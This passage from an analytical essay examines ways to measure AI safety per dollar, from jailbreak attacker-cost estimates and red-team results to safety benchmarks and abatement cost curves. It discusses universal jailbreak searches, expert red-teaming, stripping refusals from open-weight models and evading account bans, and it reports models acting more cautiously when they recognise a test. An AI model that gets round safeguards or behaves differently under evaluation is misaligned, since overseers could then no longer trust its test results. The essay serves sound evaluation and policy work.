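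The published bound is also hard to reconcile with the formula. It is $14,200 for all four models in biology, although the cost of an attempt differs among them, and it is the same whether or not the attacker uses the quick first test. On a well-defended model, nearly every candidate should fail that test, so using it should cut the attempts per candidate from 103 to about 8. If $14,200 is right without the test, the bound with it would be closer to $1,100. Claude Fable 5 would still be at least ten times as expensive to break as Grok in chemistry, but the evidence wouldn't support the hundredfold gap that FAR.AI reports.

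A more basic limit is that the bound applies only to FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but AISI's experts found one in six hours. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, but the results are compatible even if it didn't, because a model can resist 1,500 ready-made attacks and still fail against an expert who studies it for an afternoon.

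FAR.AI acknowledges most of this, warning in its announcement that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its tools and aren't market prices. Readers could still easily misread "over $14,200" as a price, especially next to an actual estimate of $102.

### How attacker cost can change when the safeguard doesn't

The dollar cost of attacking an AI model has the same weakness as the dollar cost of breaking DES. If Grok's developer halved its prices, the formula's cost for chemistry would fall from $102 to $51 with no change in the safeguards, and raising prices would make the model look safer.

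Token prices may account for some of the gap between Grok and Gemini. About one in 16 random candidates was universal against Grok and one in 56 against Gemini, a 3.5-fold difference, but the average costs of $58 and $278 differ by a factor of 4.8. The rest of the gap comes from the cost of testing each candidate, about $3.65 for Grok and $5.00 for Gemini. FAR.AI could publish the number of candidates and attempts alongside the dollar figures. Like cryptographers' count of steps, that number would leave out the effect of price.

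Expert hours can fall for a similar reason. Seven hours at $200 an hour cost $1,400. If a program could find the same jailbreak for $100 in computing, the attacker's cost would fall by 93% with the safeguard unchanged. Attackers also learn from experience. OpenAI uses some of the same outside red-teaming firms for successive launches, and notes that many of their testers build up knowledge and techniques over time. If a team takes seven hours to break this year's model and seven hours to break next year's, the second safeguard was probably stronger, because the team has improved.

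Attacker cost falls most sharply when someone publishes a jailbreak. The first person to find it has to spend time and money searching, but everyone else can copy it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it. How fast developers find and fix jailbreaks may therefore matter as much as how long the first search takes. A safeguard that takes 3 hours to break but is fixed the same day protects people better than one that takes 7 hours to break and stays broken for a month. Neither AISI's figures in hours nor FAR.AI's figures in dollars include how long a fix takes.

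Some omissions make the published costs too low. An attacker who tried 333 candidates on 8 requests each would send a company about 2,700 dangerous requests. OpenAI looks for accounts that behave like this and may restrict or ban them. FAR.AI's formula leaves out the cost of replacing a banned account, the risk of attracting the police, and the considerable work specialists put into building FAR.AI's toolkit, which an attacker would also need.

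### The cheapest model and the value of the attack

Blocked attackers can move to another company's model, so the relevant cost is the lowest among all the models that are good enough for the job. For chemistry, the lowest figure in the table is Grok's $102. If Anthropic spent heavily to raise the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 to $1 million, the attacker's cheapest option would still cost $102. The spending would help only with tasks that Claude can do and Grok can't.

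The number of such tasks is hard to estimate. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help someone build a weapon. A $102 jailbreak that produces confident mistakes could be worth less to an attacker than a $20,000 one that produces correct instructions.

The biology results are more encouraging. All four models resisted the random search, and each company blocked at least 80% of plainly dangerous biology requests before its model answered. But attackers can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it privately. AISI notes that people can cheaply remove the refusals from such models and switch off any filters, and that the developer can't repair copies already in circulation. For these models, attacker cost is close to the price of the computing.

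AISI's report on trends up to late 2025 estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a strong safeguard on a leading model keeps most people from using a new dangerous ability for several months. This period, called an "adaptation buffer", gives governments and companies time to prepare. This suggests measuring some safeguards in months of delay instead of dollars. The delay ends when the first poorly protected model catches up, however expensive the leading model is to break.

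Whether a cost is high enough to deter an attacker depends on what they can afford and hope to gain. FAR.AI classes anything above $5,000 as strong, but many individuals can afford more than that. An extortionist who sees a 2% chance of a $1 million ransom has an expected gain of $20,000, so paying $14,200 for a jailbreak would be worthwhile if other costs were small.

Those other costs are falling for cyberattacks. In December 2026, The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* reported that OpenAI's newest model had completed AISI's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as a simulated company network that had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the test with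 the model's cyber safeguards off. If an attack costs only $50 without safeguards, getting past them could be most of the attacker's total cost.

Weapons are different because someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and months of work, so $14,200 might be a small part of the total cost. That amount would not stop a well-funded group, but it might stop one angry person with little money. The possible harm is also so large that even a high attacker cost may not be enough. A safeguard that costs $1 million to break would protect very well against credit card fraud but poorly against a government's weapons programme.

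### Comparing like with like over time

A cost curve for breaking safeguards would need the same attackers, attacks and success threshold at every date. FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 comes closest. Timm and colleagues tested two models from the same developer and used the same measure of success for both. The red-teamer's candidates produced 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many or more, and the random search found more of them overall. The newer model was allowed longer answers, but this probably made little difference because the shorter limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses.

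Two models are too few to establish a trend, and FAR.AI counted jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 without giving a dollar cost. Still, the count is probably better evidence than a dollar cost, because changes in token prices don't affect it. Grok's protection improved in one domain and stayed the same or got worse in the others. The test can't show whether Claude or GPT improved, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either the current models or their predecessors.

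OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's models on a fixed set of attacks. Without the filters that protect the public versions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The prompts came from programs that OpenAI had instructed to break its earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly, and a newer model would probably resist most of them even if it were no harder to break with new attacks. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes the improvement more convincing, but the test doesn't show how long a new attacker would need to break Astra.

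Four private red-teaming firms made new attempts to jailbreak Astra, with some inside knowledge of its safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent, so the result can't be compared with AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5.

When products keep changing, price statisticians price the old and new versions side by side for a period and use the overlap to join the two series. Red teams could do something similar by testing each new model and its predecessor with both last year's attacks and this year's, under the same limit on attempts. FAR.AI plans to revise its toolkit as attacks develop, and without such an overlap its later scores won't be comparable with those from July 2026.

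Such a series wouldn't necessarily rise. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it found its November models' resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and then adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with the separate classifiers off, rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests, unlike earlier models tested the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the decline.

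## Attempts to count safety per dollar

Attacker cost doesn't cover dangers other than misuse, such as a model that deceives its own developer. Funders also can't use it to compare a filter with a training course for safety researchers, so those who fund AI safety as a whole would need a more general unit. People have tried several, and the history of lighting shows how much the choice of unit can matter.

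### The price of light

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of a lumen-hour of light back to Babylonian times. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it produces about 13 lumen-hours in an hour. Nordhaus took some of the measurements himself, burning 9 kilograms of wood and then a Roman oil lamp in front of a light meter, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

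In 1800, a thousand lumen-hours from tallow candles cost about 40 cents. In 1992, a compact fluorescent bulb produced the same light for about an eighth of a cent, according to Nordhaus's price table, reproduced in Geek Native's *The cost of light*. Nordhaus found that ordinary price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

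Much of the error comes from changes in technology. In 1855, a thousand lumen-hours cost $1.60 from sperm whale oil and 4 cents from kerosene. If a statistician replaces whale oil with kerosene in the index that year and then follows the price of a gallon of kerosene, the index will reflect later changes in that price but omit the 40-fold drop in the price of light that came from the switch.

Tracking the price of energy would have been no better, because that price doesn't reflect how much more light each kilowatt-hour came to produce. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* shows that a kilowatt-hour produced about 30 lumen-hours in Britain in 1700 and 25,000 in 2000.

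The lumen-hour works well because a meter can measure it whatever the source, and because light is what people want from a lamp. It isn't perfect, since it doesn't count other benefits, such as a wood fire's heat for cooking and warmth. A comparable unit for AI safety would have to measure the protection people get, whichever technique provides it, and mean the same thing from one year to the next.

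### Research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models of programmes that try to bring people into safety research. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models hard to fool. The formula for each participant is:

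QARYs = s × a × ∫ (h × r × p × d × q) dt

Here s converts other jobs into scientist-equivalents, and a is ability. The integral runs over a 60-year career. Within it, h is the time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity, d the discount on later work, and q the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the expected total with it minus the expected total without it.

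In the centre's simplest example, a $100,000 programme raises the relevance of 100 researchers' work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. That gives 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million. Adjusting for productivity, departures and discounting cut the estimates for three real programmes about 14-fold. The same reduction would bring this example down to roughly 43 QARYs per $1 million.

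The highest estimate was for a social event at a machine learning conference, which cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 QARYs, or about 29,000 per $1 million. The estimate for a workshop at the same conference was 3,300 per $1 million. For the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for teenagers that also had other aims, it was under 5. The centre said the models had helped it evaluate programmes but called them a starting point for discussion. Others have borrowed the idea, and the discussion of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp Arb Research* includes a rough figure of 333 per $1 million for a training programme, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten adjusted years of work.

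These numbers depend heavily on judgement. The centre counted a professor as ten scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one. It valued research on hidden backdoors 10 times as much as the standard topic, and research on stopping models from seeking power 100 times as much. It also discounted research by 20% a year, so a year of work today was worth six years of work done eight years from now. If research is instead assumed to become 20% more valuable each year, a year of work today is worth less than three months of work done eight years from now. The value of training a student who will start work in eight years differs 26-fold between these two assumptions.

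Even with perfect weights, a QARY measures effort rather than results, so a year of research that leads nowhere counts the same as a year that solves the problem.

### Reduction in existential risk

Some funders and writers in the effective altruism movement try to directly estimate reductions in the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. They often express these reductions in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

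In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two minimums gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or $10 billion per basis point. In an interview the same year, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a rough figure of $200 trillion per "world saved" for the last dollar it expected to spend, or $20 billion per basis point.

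The result depends directly on the baseline risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 3% among AI specialists. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. The table keeps Greaves and MacAskill's other assumption, that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and changes only the baseline.

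| Baseline | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction, in percentage points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1% | 0.001 | $10 billion |
| Tournament forecasters | 0.38% | 0.0038 | $2.6 billion |
| Tournament AI specialists | 3% | 0.03 | $330 million |
| Ord | 10% | 0.1 | $100 million |

The same grant looks a hundred times better in the last row than in the first. The true gap may be smaller, since people who think catastrophe is likely often do so because they think the problem is hard, and they might expect $1 billion to remove much less than 1% of the risk. Nobody has measured how much of the risk $1 billion would remove, either.

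This unit is closer to what funders care about than a research year, but it would make a strange cost curve. If new models led forecasters to double their baseline estimate of risk, the cost of a basis point would halve, and safety would seem cheaper because the world had become more dangerous.

### Benchmark points

A funder could calculate safety per dollar without forecasts by dividing the points gained on safety benchmarks by the money spent. Developers publish these scores for many new models, but a lot of them go up even when nobody has spent anything on safety.

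*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths into one capability score, then checked whether the most capable models also ranked highest on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

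| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| GCG | Resisting an automated jailbreak | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
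| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of safety benchmarks have this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements as safety progress.

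A company that trains a bigger model will probably gain points on TruthfulQA without extra safety work, so its safety spending per point will fall. The same company would probably lose points on sycophancy, which would make its safety spending look wasted. Scores on the weapons benchmark get worse as models become more capable, almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology is rated less safe even if it would refuse to share what it knows. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers may do more good elsewhere because truthfulness is likely to improve anyway, not because it is unimportant.

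*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy by putting models under pressure to lie. Accuracy had an 87% correlation with the computing used in training, but larger models weren't reliably more honest, and none of the leading models was honest in more than 46% of cases.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. The correct answer to many BBQ questions is "not answerable", and a model can get these wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning.

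It is also possible to score points without any safety at all. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this beat five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

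Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a widely used collection. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94% of the time on average, so a developer who made a model much safer could gain only a few points, and the cost per point would rise sharply.

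### Several kinds of safety

A funder might hope to get around these flaws by averaging many benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether there is a single quantity to average. Two of the researchers work at AISI. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and analysed them with a method from school and military testing:

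chance of a safe answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 2 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for underlying factors in the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One factor was clearly too few, but refusal strictness and contextual harm were fairly closely related, and the researchers couldn't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

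The factors also matter because some scores tend to fall as others rise. Models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only one penalises over-refusal. If a model gains 10 points on each of those five and loses 20 on the over-refusal test, its average over all eight rises by nearly 4 points, even though many users would find it worse. Any total depends on the weight given to each kind of safety. Canale's separate targets for each risk avoid this problem but produce several costs instead of one.

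The same research did make benchmarks cheaper to run. All else equal, a question reveals the most about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing it, about five times as much as when the model has a 95% chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore had a program choose each question based on the answers so far. For three of the benchmarks, about ten questions each were enough to estimate a model's score, compared with the usual 296, 438 and 1,318. That cuts the cost of running them by 97 to 99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports similar savings on some benchmarks and much smaller ones on others.

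The short test lowers the price of measuring safety, which is an input to safety work, but it doesn't make any model safer. The saving is useful because checking took much of the chip time in Canale's experiments. However, someone first has to run the full benchmark on many models, and the short test reproduces the full benchmark's score, including its flaws.

### Incidents avoided

One approach is to count accidents and misuse. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of such incidents, drawn largely from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index used it to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

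It is hard to tell from that increase whether AI became more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. If journalists became more interested in AI, the true number of incidents may not have changed. The count also gives an embarrassing chatbot answer the same weight as a death. Most importantly, it leaves out the incidents that safety spending prevented.

### Why the difficulty may last

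Better data would solve some of these problems but probably not all. Engineers can measure the sulphur entering and leaving a scrubber. The equivalent for an AI safeguard would be the number of attacks that would have succeeded without it. A company can count blocked requests, but it rarely knows which of them came from people who were able and willing to cause harm. The number of attacks a safeguard prevents can also fall without any change to the safeguard, because attackers adapt.

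Another obstacle may be that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. A check for odd patterns of answers detected the change in at least 80% of runs when a model became more cautious on only some questions, but in only 35% when it became more cautious on all of them. Detecting most of the remaining cases required the model's earlier results. The researchers haven't shown that these checks would work on a model trained to evade them.

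The worst disasters are too rare for counting them to show whether a grant worked. If a catastrophe has a fixed chance of happening each year and ten years pass without one, the chance could still be as high as 26% a year, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. No funder can wait that long, and AI systems will have changed completely in the meantime.

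### Modelled risk in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators also have few disasters to measure, but they still put numbers on safety. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion.

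That holds only if the failures are independent. If one in every hundred failures of the first system also disables the other two, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1 in 100,000, 10,000 times higher. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems at once, and 112 people died.

American nuclear regulators go further and calculate something close to safety per dollar. They assign a value of $5,200 to avoiding one person-rem of radiation, which is one rem of exposure for one person. Suppose a $1 million modification lowers a reactor's chance of a serious accident by 1 in 100,000 a year for 30 years, and such an accident would expose the public to a million person-rem. The modification avoids 300 person-rem on average, worth $1.56 million, so it passes the cost-benefit test.

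Experience can eventually correct such models. A 1975 US government study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, at least five power reactors worldwide had melted down in roughly 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the study covered American designs and Chernobyl was a very different reactor, but it suggests that a careful estimate can be several times too low and still be useful for deciding which repairs to make first.

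AI developers could build similar models for particular dangers, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and a separate monitoring system misses 10%, an attack gets past both 0.5% of the time, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the same disguise fools both, the rate could reach 5%. Aircraft engineers also had failure rates from millions of hours of flight under unchanging physical laws, whereas a filter's miss rate comes from known attacks and can jump when someone invents a new one.

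A modelled risk would be much less reliable for AI than for aircraft, but developers would at least have to state their assumptions to calculate it. They could then recalculate last year's risk with this year's assumptions before comparing the two years. Otherwise, the estimated cost of reducing risk might fall only because they had revised their guess about the attackers.

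## Abatement cost curves and the ranking of safety measures

American nuclear regulators judge one reactor modification at a time, but climate policymakers had to compare dozens of measures at once, from insulating houses to building nuclear plants. Many of these policymakers used a marginal abatement cost curve, a chart that ranks ways of cutting emissions by cost per tonne, with the width of each bar showing how many tonnes that measure could cut. People who fund or regulate AI safety also have to choose between very different measures, so a similar chart would help them if anyone could draw one.

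### How McKinsey built its curves

The best-known curves came from the consulting firm McKinsey. For its first global one, Enkvist, Nauclér and Rosander (2007), in *A cost curve for greenhouse gas reduction*, estimated what each measure would cost in 2030:

cost per tonne = (added yearly cost − yearly savings) ÷ tonnes avoided per year

The added cost includes depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its life. Suppose that each year, insulating a house costs €60 on this basis, saves €100 in heating and avoids half a tonne of emissions. Its cost is (60 − 100) ÷ 0.5, or −€80 per tonne. Replacing fossil fuel power with wind was estimated to cost about €20 more for each tonne avoided.

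To use the curve, a policymaker starts with the cheapest bar on the left and moves right until the widths add up to the target. Enkvist and colleagues expected yearly emissions of 58 billion tonnes by 2030 without new action. One commonly discussed climate target required cutting 26 billion of those, and the most expensive measure needed to reach it cost €40 a tonne. *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Gillingham and Stock, 2018) reproduces McKinsey's 2009 update, which raised the cut-off to €60 and showed the most each measure could achieve if everyone pursued it aggressively.

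The bars below zero attracted the most attention. Almost a quarter of the cuts available for €40 or less would pay for themselves, mainly in buildings and transport. The savings on the left of the chart could therefore offset much of the spending on the right. Grist's *We're from Wall Street and we're here to help* called it a "stunning conclusion" that the measures needed to meet the target had a net cost near zero.

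Many economists were suspicious, because if insulation saves money, it is odd that so many people haven't bought it. Some probably can't afford it or don't know about it, but the engineers may also have overestimated the savings. Gillingham and Stock describe a randomised trial of a programme to insulate American homes. Engineers had estimated that the programme would save money, but it had a net cost of about $350 per ton of carbon dioxide. The researchers who ran the trial mostly blamed flaws in the engineering models.

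Some of the savings are real. It costs very little to send households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', and the estimated abatement cost is −$190 per ton. But the letters don't cut emissions by much, and part of their effect wears off.

### Why the curve misranks measures that save money

*The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* (Taylor, 2012) showed that the curve can rank money-saving measures in the wrong order even when the savings are real. (This is Simon Taylor, not the Taylor who studied scrubbers.) Suppose two measures each save $100, but one cuts emissions by 10 tonnes and the other by 1 tonne. The first is better, but its cost is −$10 per tonne and the other's is −$100, so the curve puts the worse measure first.

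Ranking measures by cost per tonne works when they cost money, because cutting more tonnes lowers the cost per tonne. But when a measure saves money, cutting more tonnes makes its cost per tonne less negative, so it ranks worse.

Taylor found what looks like a real example in McKinsey's 2007 curve for British industry. The curve ranked improvements to building structure, at about −€140 per tonne, ahead of better lighting, at about −€115. By Taylor's estimate, each megawatt-hour saved through lighting was worth more money and avoided more emissions (€62 and 0.54 tonnes) than one saved through building structure (€51 and 0.36 tonnes).

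No other formula fixes this, because none meets both of the conditions that Taylor thought any score should meet. The first is that a measure's score should improve if it saves more money or cuts more emissions. The second is that two measures should never tie if an investor who cares only about money would prefer one and an environmentalist who cares only about emissions would prefer the other. Multiplying money saved by tonnes cut fails the second condition, since saving $1,000 and 1 tonne would tie with saving $100 and 10 tonnes. Taylor argues that only a score based on the ratio of money to tonnes can avoid such ties. But that score fails the first condition, since saving $100 and 10 tonnes would tie with saving $10 and 1 tonne.

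Taylor's alternative replaces the single score with Pareto ranking. One measure beats another if it is at least as good on both money and emissions and better on one. The measures that no other measure beats form the top group. The analyst then removes them and repeats the process to find the next group. The main drawback is that this method can leave many measures tied.

A price on carbon would also settle the ranking. At $50 a tonne, two measures that each save $100 are worth $600 if one cuts 10 tonnes and $150 if the other cuts 1 tonne. Taylor rejects using a carbon price because investors and environmentalists would disagree about what it should be. That objection seems too strict for government decisions, since governments already choose such values. The Obama administration used about $46 per ton. The misranking does no harm if a government carries out every measure that saves money,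 but it matters when staff or funds are limited.

### What the bars leave out

*Marginal abatement cost curves* (Kesicki and Ekins, 2012) lists further problems, several of which also affect measures that cost money. One is that McKinsey's formula left out hidden costs, including the cost of setting up a system to carry out the measures and the household's time and trouble. In the insulation example, if the household values the trouble of clearing the loft and dealing with builders at €50 a year, the cost rises from −€80 to +€20 per tonne.

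Several countries, including Indonesia and Guyana, used McKinsey's approach to plan how to reduce deforestation. According to Mongabay's *Leading model undervalues true cost of reducing deforestation, says report* (2010), the Rainforest Foundation UK argued that McKinsey's cost curve made saving forests look cheaper than it was. Kesicki and Ekins also thought deforestation was particularly hard to fit into a cost curve.

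Measures also affect one another. Efficient light bulbs avoid a lot of emissions if the electricity comes from coal, but almost none if wind farms have already replaced the coal. An analyst who calculates each bar separately can count the same tonnes twice. Measures can also reinforce one another, since electric cars avoid more emissions when the electricity is clean. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University make this point about solar power and electric cars, and have estimated American abatement costs with a model of the whole energy system rather than measure by measure.

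The third problem is that the curves don't show uncertainty. Enkvist and colleagues assumed that 85% of coal plants built after 2020 would capture their carbon dioxide and store it underground, for €20 to €30 a tonne by 2030. On the chart, the 3.1 billion tonnes this would save look as dependable as the savings from insulation, but hardly any of the coal plants built since 2020 capture their carbon. The McKinsey team admitted that its assumptions were debatable, but the chart doesn't show which bars depend on the boldest ones. The National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) similarly warns that such a curve gives the illusion that every option is equally likely to happen.

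### Slow measures and falling prices

A curve for a single year also doesn't show how long each measure takes. In *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2013) used an invented example with two options. The cheap option costs $30 a tonne and can eventually cut emissions by 1.5 billion tonnes a year, while the "deep" option costs $60 a tonne and can eventually cut 3.5 billion. Because workers, factories and equipment are limited, the annual cut can grow by at most 60 million tonnes each year for the cheap option and 50 million for the deep one.

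Suppose the target is to cut emissions by 3.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050. The cheap option can supply 1.5 billion, which takes 25 years, and the deep option has to supply the other 2.25 billion, which takes 45 years. The least expensive plan therefore starts the deep option in 2006 and leaves the cheap one until 2026. A government that focused on the cheapest cuts and left the deep option until 2021 could cut only 3 billion tonnes a year by 2050, however much it was willing to pay.

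The best order also depends on the type of target. When Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte limited total emissions over the whole period instead of emissions in 2050, it was never best to start the deep option before the cheap one. But under a strict limit, it was still best to start the deep option before the cheap one had reached its full potential. In either case, working through the bars strictly from left to right would have been a mistake.

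Buying an expensive measure can also make it cheaper later. Gillingham and Stock call the cost of a single project its static cost. Its dynamic cost also includes its effect on the cost of later projects. Subsidies for solar panels had static costs of $140 to $2,100 per ton in the studies they reviewed, far more than most governments would pay just to cut a ton of emissions. But the price of panels fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2015, and Gillingham and Stock think the early subsidies helped lower it. By 2018, they estimated the cost of replacing existing coal power with large new solar plants at $28 per ton.

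Suppose a subsidy spends $300 million to avoid 1 million tonnes of emissions, or $300 a tonne. If the purchases also lower the cost of avoiding another 100 million tonnes later by $2 a tonne, they save $200 million. Ignoring interest, the dynamic cost is then $100 a tonne. Much of the saving may go to other countries, as happened when German subsidies helped make solar panels cheaper for everyone.

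People can use this argument to justify almost any expensive measure if nobody checks whether the price falls. Nuclear power had decades of research subsidies and became more expensive. For some work, such as digging up streets to seal leaking gas pipes, the methods are already well understood, so the static cost is a good enough guide.

### The curve as a first screen

Despite these problems, a rough ranking can be better than none. *Proper use of the abatement cost to steer the transition*, from the French climate economics institute I4CE, points out that someone with a fixed budget will cut the most emissions by choosing the measures with the lowest cost per tonne. This holds if the measures are independent, cost money and can start at once. Strachan and Kesicki (2011), in *Marginal abatement cost (MAC) curves*, accept the curves as an illustrative guide as long as policymakers don't rely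 on them alone. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte also credit the curves with showing the public why energy efficiency matters.

Newer curves can account for interactions by estimating the cost of combinations of measures. Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2025), in *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves*, considered nine measures for a European cement plant. A plant can adopt or skip each one, which gives 512 possible combinations. Only 18 were efficient, meaning that no other combination had lower emissions without costing more. The results also show why an average cost can mislead. A plant would cut its emissions by 34% at a carbon price of €85 per ton, but by 78% at €126.

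That method works because engineers can estimate the emissions from each combination. It would not help with measures whose joint effect nobody can measure.

### AI safety measures on the same chart

The table applies McKinsey's template to five kinds of AI safety work. Interpretability is research into how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Security here means protecting a model's parameters from theft.

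| Measure | What could go in the cost column | What the benefit column would need |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Computing, lost capability and over-refusals | Harm prevented after attackers have tried jailbreaks and other models |
| Classifiers | Computing, over-refusals and human review | Harm from attacks that refusal training would have missed |
| Outside testing | Testers' time and any launch delay | Harm avoided because the developer fixed what testers found |
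| Interpretability | Researchers' pay and computing | Harm avoided by finding problems that other methods would have missed |
| Security | Staff, equipment and slower work | Thefts prevented, and the harm the thieves would have done |

A developer could get most of the costs of its safety measures from its own accounts, but it can't fill in the benefits because safety has no common unit like the tonne of emissions avoided. Without one, the developer can't draw the chart's bars, since their widths are benefits and their heights are costs divided by benefits.

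Much of each measure's benefit also depends on what else is done. A test prevents nothing if the developer ignores the result. Security and filters depend on each other. Thieves who copy a model can run it without its filters, and if the public version has no safeguards, someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't need to steal the model. The two together could therefore be worth more than the sum of their separate benefits, as with electric cars and clean electricity.

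Taylor's ranking problem would also appear. Training on human preferences made language models more useful, so for many companies it pays for itself. Suppose two training methods each add $1 million in profit, but one prevents ten times as much harm. On a chart of cost per unit of harm prevented, the less protective method would rank first. This is a real danger because companies already have good reason to choose safety measures that improve their products.

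Interpretability looks most like Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's deep option, since it may take many years and stops few attacks today. If it is the only reliable way to detect a model that hides its intentions, starting late would be a serious mistake. But their plan starts the deep option early because the planner knows how much it will eventually achieve, and nobody knows that about interpretability.

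The static cost of interpretability research may also be misleading, because the research can make other safety measures cheaper. Researchers had used linear probes for years to study what models represent internally before Anthropic used one to make its weapons filter much cheaper. Counting the research as an interpretability cost but crediting the saving to classifiers would undervalue the research.

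### What a second filter is worth

Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks a year and can buy two filters, each of which costs $90,000 and stops 90% of attacks. The first filter it buys stops 900 attacks, at $100 per attack. The value of the second depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. In the table, an attack is blocked if either filter catches it.

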